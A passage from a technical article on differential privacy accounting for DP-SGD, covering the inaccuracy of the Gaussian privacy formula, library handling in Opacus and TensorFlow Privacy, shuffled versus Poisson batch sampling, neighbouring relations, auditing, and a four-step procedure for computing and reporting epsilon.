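Choosing "gdp" gives the Gaussian formula and triggers the run-time warning in Opacus's source code. The documentation page for *GaussianAccountant* doesn't include this warning, and the Privacy Engine page lists the three options without comment. The warning therefore reaches people who run the code and read their logs.

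TensorFlow's *gdp_accountant.py* (2020) implements the formula with no warning or error bound. Its version for fixed-size batches defines σ as the noise standard deviation divided by 2C, whereas DP-SGD software normally divides by C. Someone who enters σ = 1 without converting it gets μ = 1.71p√T, but the correct input is 0.5, which gives μ = 10.3p√T.

The rest of TensorFlow Privacy has moved to other accountants. *tf_privacy.compute_dp_sgd_privacy* is deprecated, partly because it assumes Poisson sampling, "which is rarely used in practice". Its documentation directs users to *tf_privacy.compute_dp_sgd_privacy_statement*, which uses a Rényi accountant by default and prints a report with the assumptions behind each number. For ε alone, the documentation recommends Google's dp-accounting library, which has no Gaussian accountant.

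The documentation of SecretFlow, a framework for privacy-preserving computation, still lists functions that compute μ from the Gaussian formula for both sampling schemes and convert it to ε.

### A procedure

The formula remains the best tool for exploring, since it shows at once what happens to μ when the batch size or the number of epochs changes. The final σ should come from a method with a proven upper bound. In practice this takes four steps:

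1. Use the formula to narrow down p, T and σ, and to see roughly what the target ε costs in noise.
2. Fix p and T, and search for the smallest σ at which the upper bound of a numerical accountant is at or below the target. With the accountant of Gopi and colleagues, a tolerance ε_error of 0.01 keeps the upper bound within about 0.02 of the lower one.
3. After training, recompute ε with the p, σ and T that the run really used. Early stopping, a restart or a change in batch size all alter the result.
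4. Publish p, σ, T and δ along with ε, and name the accountant, the sampling scheme, the neighbouring relation and the unit of privacy, such as one image or one user.

Anyone who has the parameters in step 4 can repeat the calculation. A reader who finds ε = 0.70 at δ = 10⁻⁵ for a run with σ = 0.8, p = 0.001 and T = 10,000 can calculate in seconds that the true value is 0.80. If a paper reports only ε and δ, the reader can't detect the error.

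*VaultGemma* is a good model for such a report. It gives the number of steps, expected batch size, σ, ε, δ, sampling scheme, neighbouring relation and accountant, and states that the guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens. It also notes that copies of a repeated sequence count as separate units, so the guarantee is weaker for text that occurs several times in the data. The only figure missing is the number of sequences, which readers have to estimate to calculate p.

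### Shuffled batches

Even an exact accountant gives the wrong ε if the training program doesn't match the accountant's assumptions. The most common mismatch is training on shuffled batches but calculating ε for Poisson sampling.

*Bridging the Privacy Accounting Gap in DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2025) compares Poisson sampling with shuffling over one epoch of 10,000 steps at σ = 0.4. At ε = 4, δ is at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ with Poisson sampling but at least 0.226 with shuffling. Even at ε = 12, δ with shuffling is at least 7.5 × 10⁻⁵.

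The lower bound comes from a dataset in which every example has gradient −1 except the target, which has gradient +1. The attacker has to decide whether the target is present or has been replaced by an empty record with gradient 0. In batches of fixed size b, the sum without noise is −b + 2 for the batch with the target, −b + 1 for the batch with the empty record, and −b for every other batch. The attacker adds b to each noisy sum and checks whether any result is above 2.2. At σ = 0.4, this happens with probability 31% if the target is present and 0.15% if it is not.

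An observer can infer the target's position from the other examples, because exactly one batch contains one fewer of them. Under Poisson sampling, each example enters a batch independently of the others, so the other examples provide no information about the target's position.

This error adds to the error from the Gaussian approximation. For the same run, at δ = 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, the formula gives ε ≈ 0.8. The true ε can be as high as 4 with Poisson sampling and is above 12 for the shuffled program.

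Software documentation has been optimistic about ε for shuffled data. A sample report in the slides for *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* covers five epochs at σ = 2. It gives ε = 12.595 if each example occurs once per epoch in an arbitrary order, and 1.199 assuming Poisson sampling, with a note that the true ε for shuffled data is believed to be closer to the smaller figure. The lower bounds of Chua and colleagues show that this belief is wrong at low noise. Opacus uses Poisson sampling by default but lets users switch it off, and its documentation describes the resulting ε as something that may be a "good approximation".

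One practical remedy is truncated Poisson sampling, which draws each batch by Poisson sampling, then pads small batches with empty examples and randomly drops examples from batches that exceed a maximum size. This gives the fixed shapes that hardware needs. It increases δ by at most T(1 + e^ε) times the probability that a batch exceeds the maximum, and raising the maximum slightly makes this increase negligible. *VaultGemma* used this method and reported that padding took up less than 2% of each batch.

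The other remedy, balls-and-bins sampling, puts each example into one random batch per epoch, as in random allocation. It is almost as easy to implement as shuffling, and Chua and colleagues found that it gave similar accuracy in their experiments. At their settings, its privacy was similar to or better than that of Poisson sampling. It needs its own accounting because its steps are not independent.

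### Neighbours and worst cases

An ε also depends on which datasets count as neighbours. The values above assume that neighbours differ by adding or removing one example. Under the substitution relation, where one example replaces another, the guarantee is weaker. Chua and colleagues give a general conversion, in which an algorithm that satisfies (ε, δ) for adding or removing satisfies (2ε, δ(1 + e^ε)) for substitution. For example, (1.34, 10⁻⁵) becomes (2.68, 4.8 × 10⁻⁵). Direct calculations usually give a smaller ε than this, but ε values from papers that use different relations are not comparable without some conversion.

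Lebeda and colleagues show that the pair of datasets that is worst for a single step may not be worst for T steps, although many accountants assume it is. A pair can have the largest δ at every ε ≥ 0 for one step but not after composition, because composition also uses outputs with negative privacy loss, which a comparison at ε ≥ 0 does not cover. A valid dominating pair must therefore also have the largest δ at every negative ε.

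Their counterexample uses Laplace noise. For DP-SGD with Poisson sampling, composing separately for each order of the two datasets avoids the problem. The problem remains for fixed-size batches under substitution, where Lebeda and colleagues, like Bok, found that a numerical accountant does not always give a smaller ε than the Rényi accountant. Anyone training this way should run both and use the smaller ε, since both are valid upper bounds.

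*Source code for flwr.supercore.privacy_accounting*, from the federated learning framework Flower, has named settings for the neighbouring relation and the sampling method, so users have to think about which ones apply.

### Does a weaker attacker excuse a low ε?

The stated ε applies to an attacker who sees every intermediate model, and few real attackers do. One could argue that the error is harmless when the stated ε is 8.68 and the true one is 9.5, because in practice the model leaks far less than either value allows.

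There is good evidence that real leakage is low. Steinke and colleagues propose a heuristic for estimating leakage to an attacker who sees only the final model. It assumes a linear loss function, so each example's gradient stays the same throughout training and the final model depends only on the sum of the noisy updates. The attacker then has to distinguish N(0, σ²T) from the same noise plus a Binomial(T, p) count of the person's appearances, and this comparison has an exact numerical answer.

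For a language model fine-tuned on conversations, they compare this heuristic with the standard analysis and with the strongest attacks they could mount.

| Batch size | Standard ε | Heuristic ε | ε shown by attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

The standard ε more than triples as the batches shrink, while the heuristic estimate and the attack results barely change. Given these numbers, an error of 0.8 in the standard ε looks minor.

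But the gap between the calculated ε and the ε estimated from attacks depends on keeping the intermediate models secret. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) attacked DP-SGD with access to every update and the ability to insert a gradient of their choice. Their estimates of ε nearly matched the standard analysis, even on ordinary datasets and with only two training runs. Against this attacker, who is realistic in federated training, the standard analysis leaves almost no margin to offset an underestimated ε.

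Keeping the intermediate models secret does not guarantee the slack, as Annamalai's loss function showed. Steinke and colleagues construct counterexamples to the heuristic too. Some use regularizers (extra terms in the loss) that cancel part of the noise, and others use data that makes the final model encode the whole training history. They write that heuristics "cannot replace rigorous theoretical analyses".

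The two errors are also unrelated, since the slack from secrecy depends on the model, the data and the attacker, while the formula's error depends on p, σ, T and δ. The slack is therefore not guaranteed to cover the formula's error, which would be a factor of seven or more for settings like those of *VaultGemma*. Anyone who wants credit for keeping the intermediate models secret can report a correct standard ε alongside the heuristic value and its assumption, so that readers can decide how much to trust the assumption.

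Auditing also does not reliably expose an ε that is too low. An audit of the σ = 1.06 run would have to distinguish an ε of 1.40 from 1.34, which is hard with any realistic number of training runs. Some audits also depend on an accountant. In their experiments on image classifiers, Steinke and colleagues take p and T as known, estimate only the noise multiplier from the attack, and convert it into ε. Such an audit can detect a program that adds too little noise, but if the auditor converts with the Gaussian formula, the result contains the same error as the original claim, so the audit does not reveal it.
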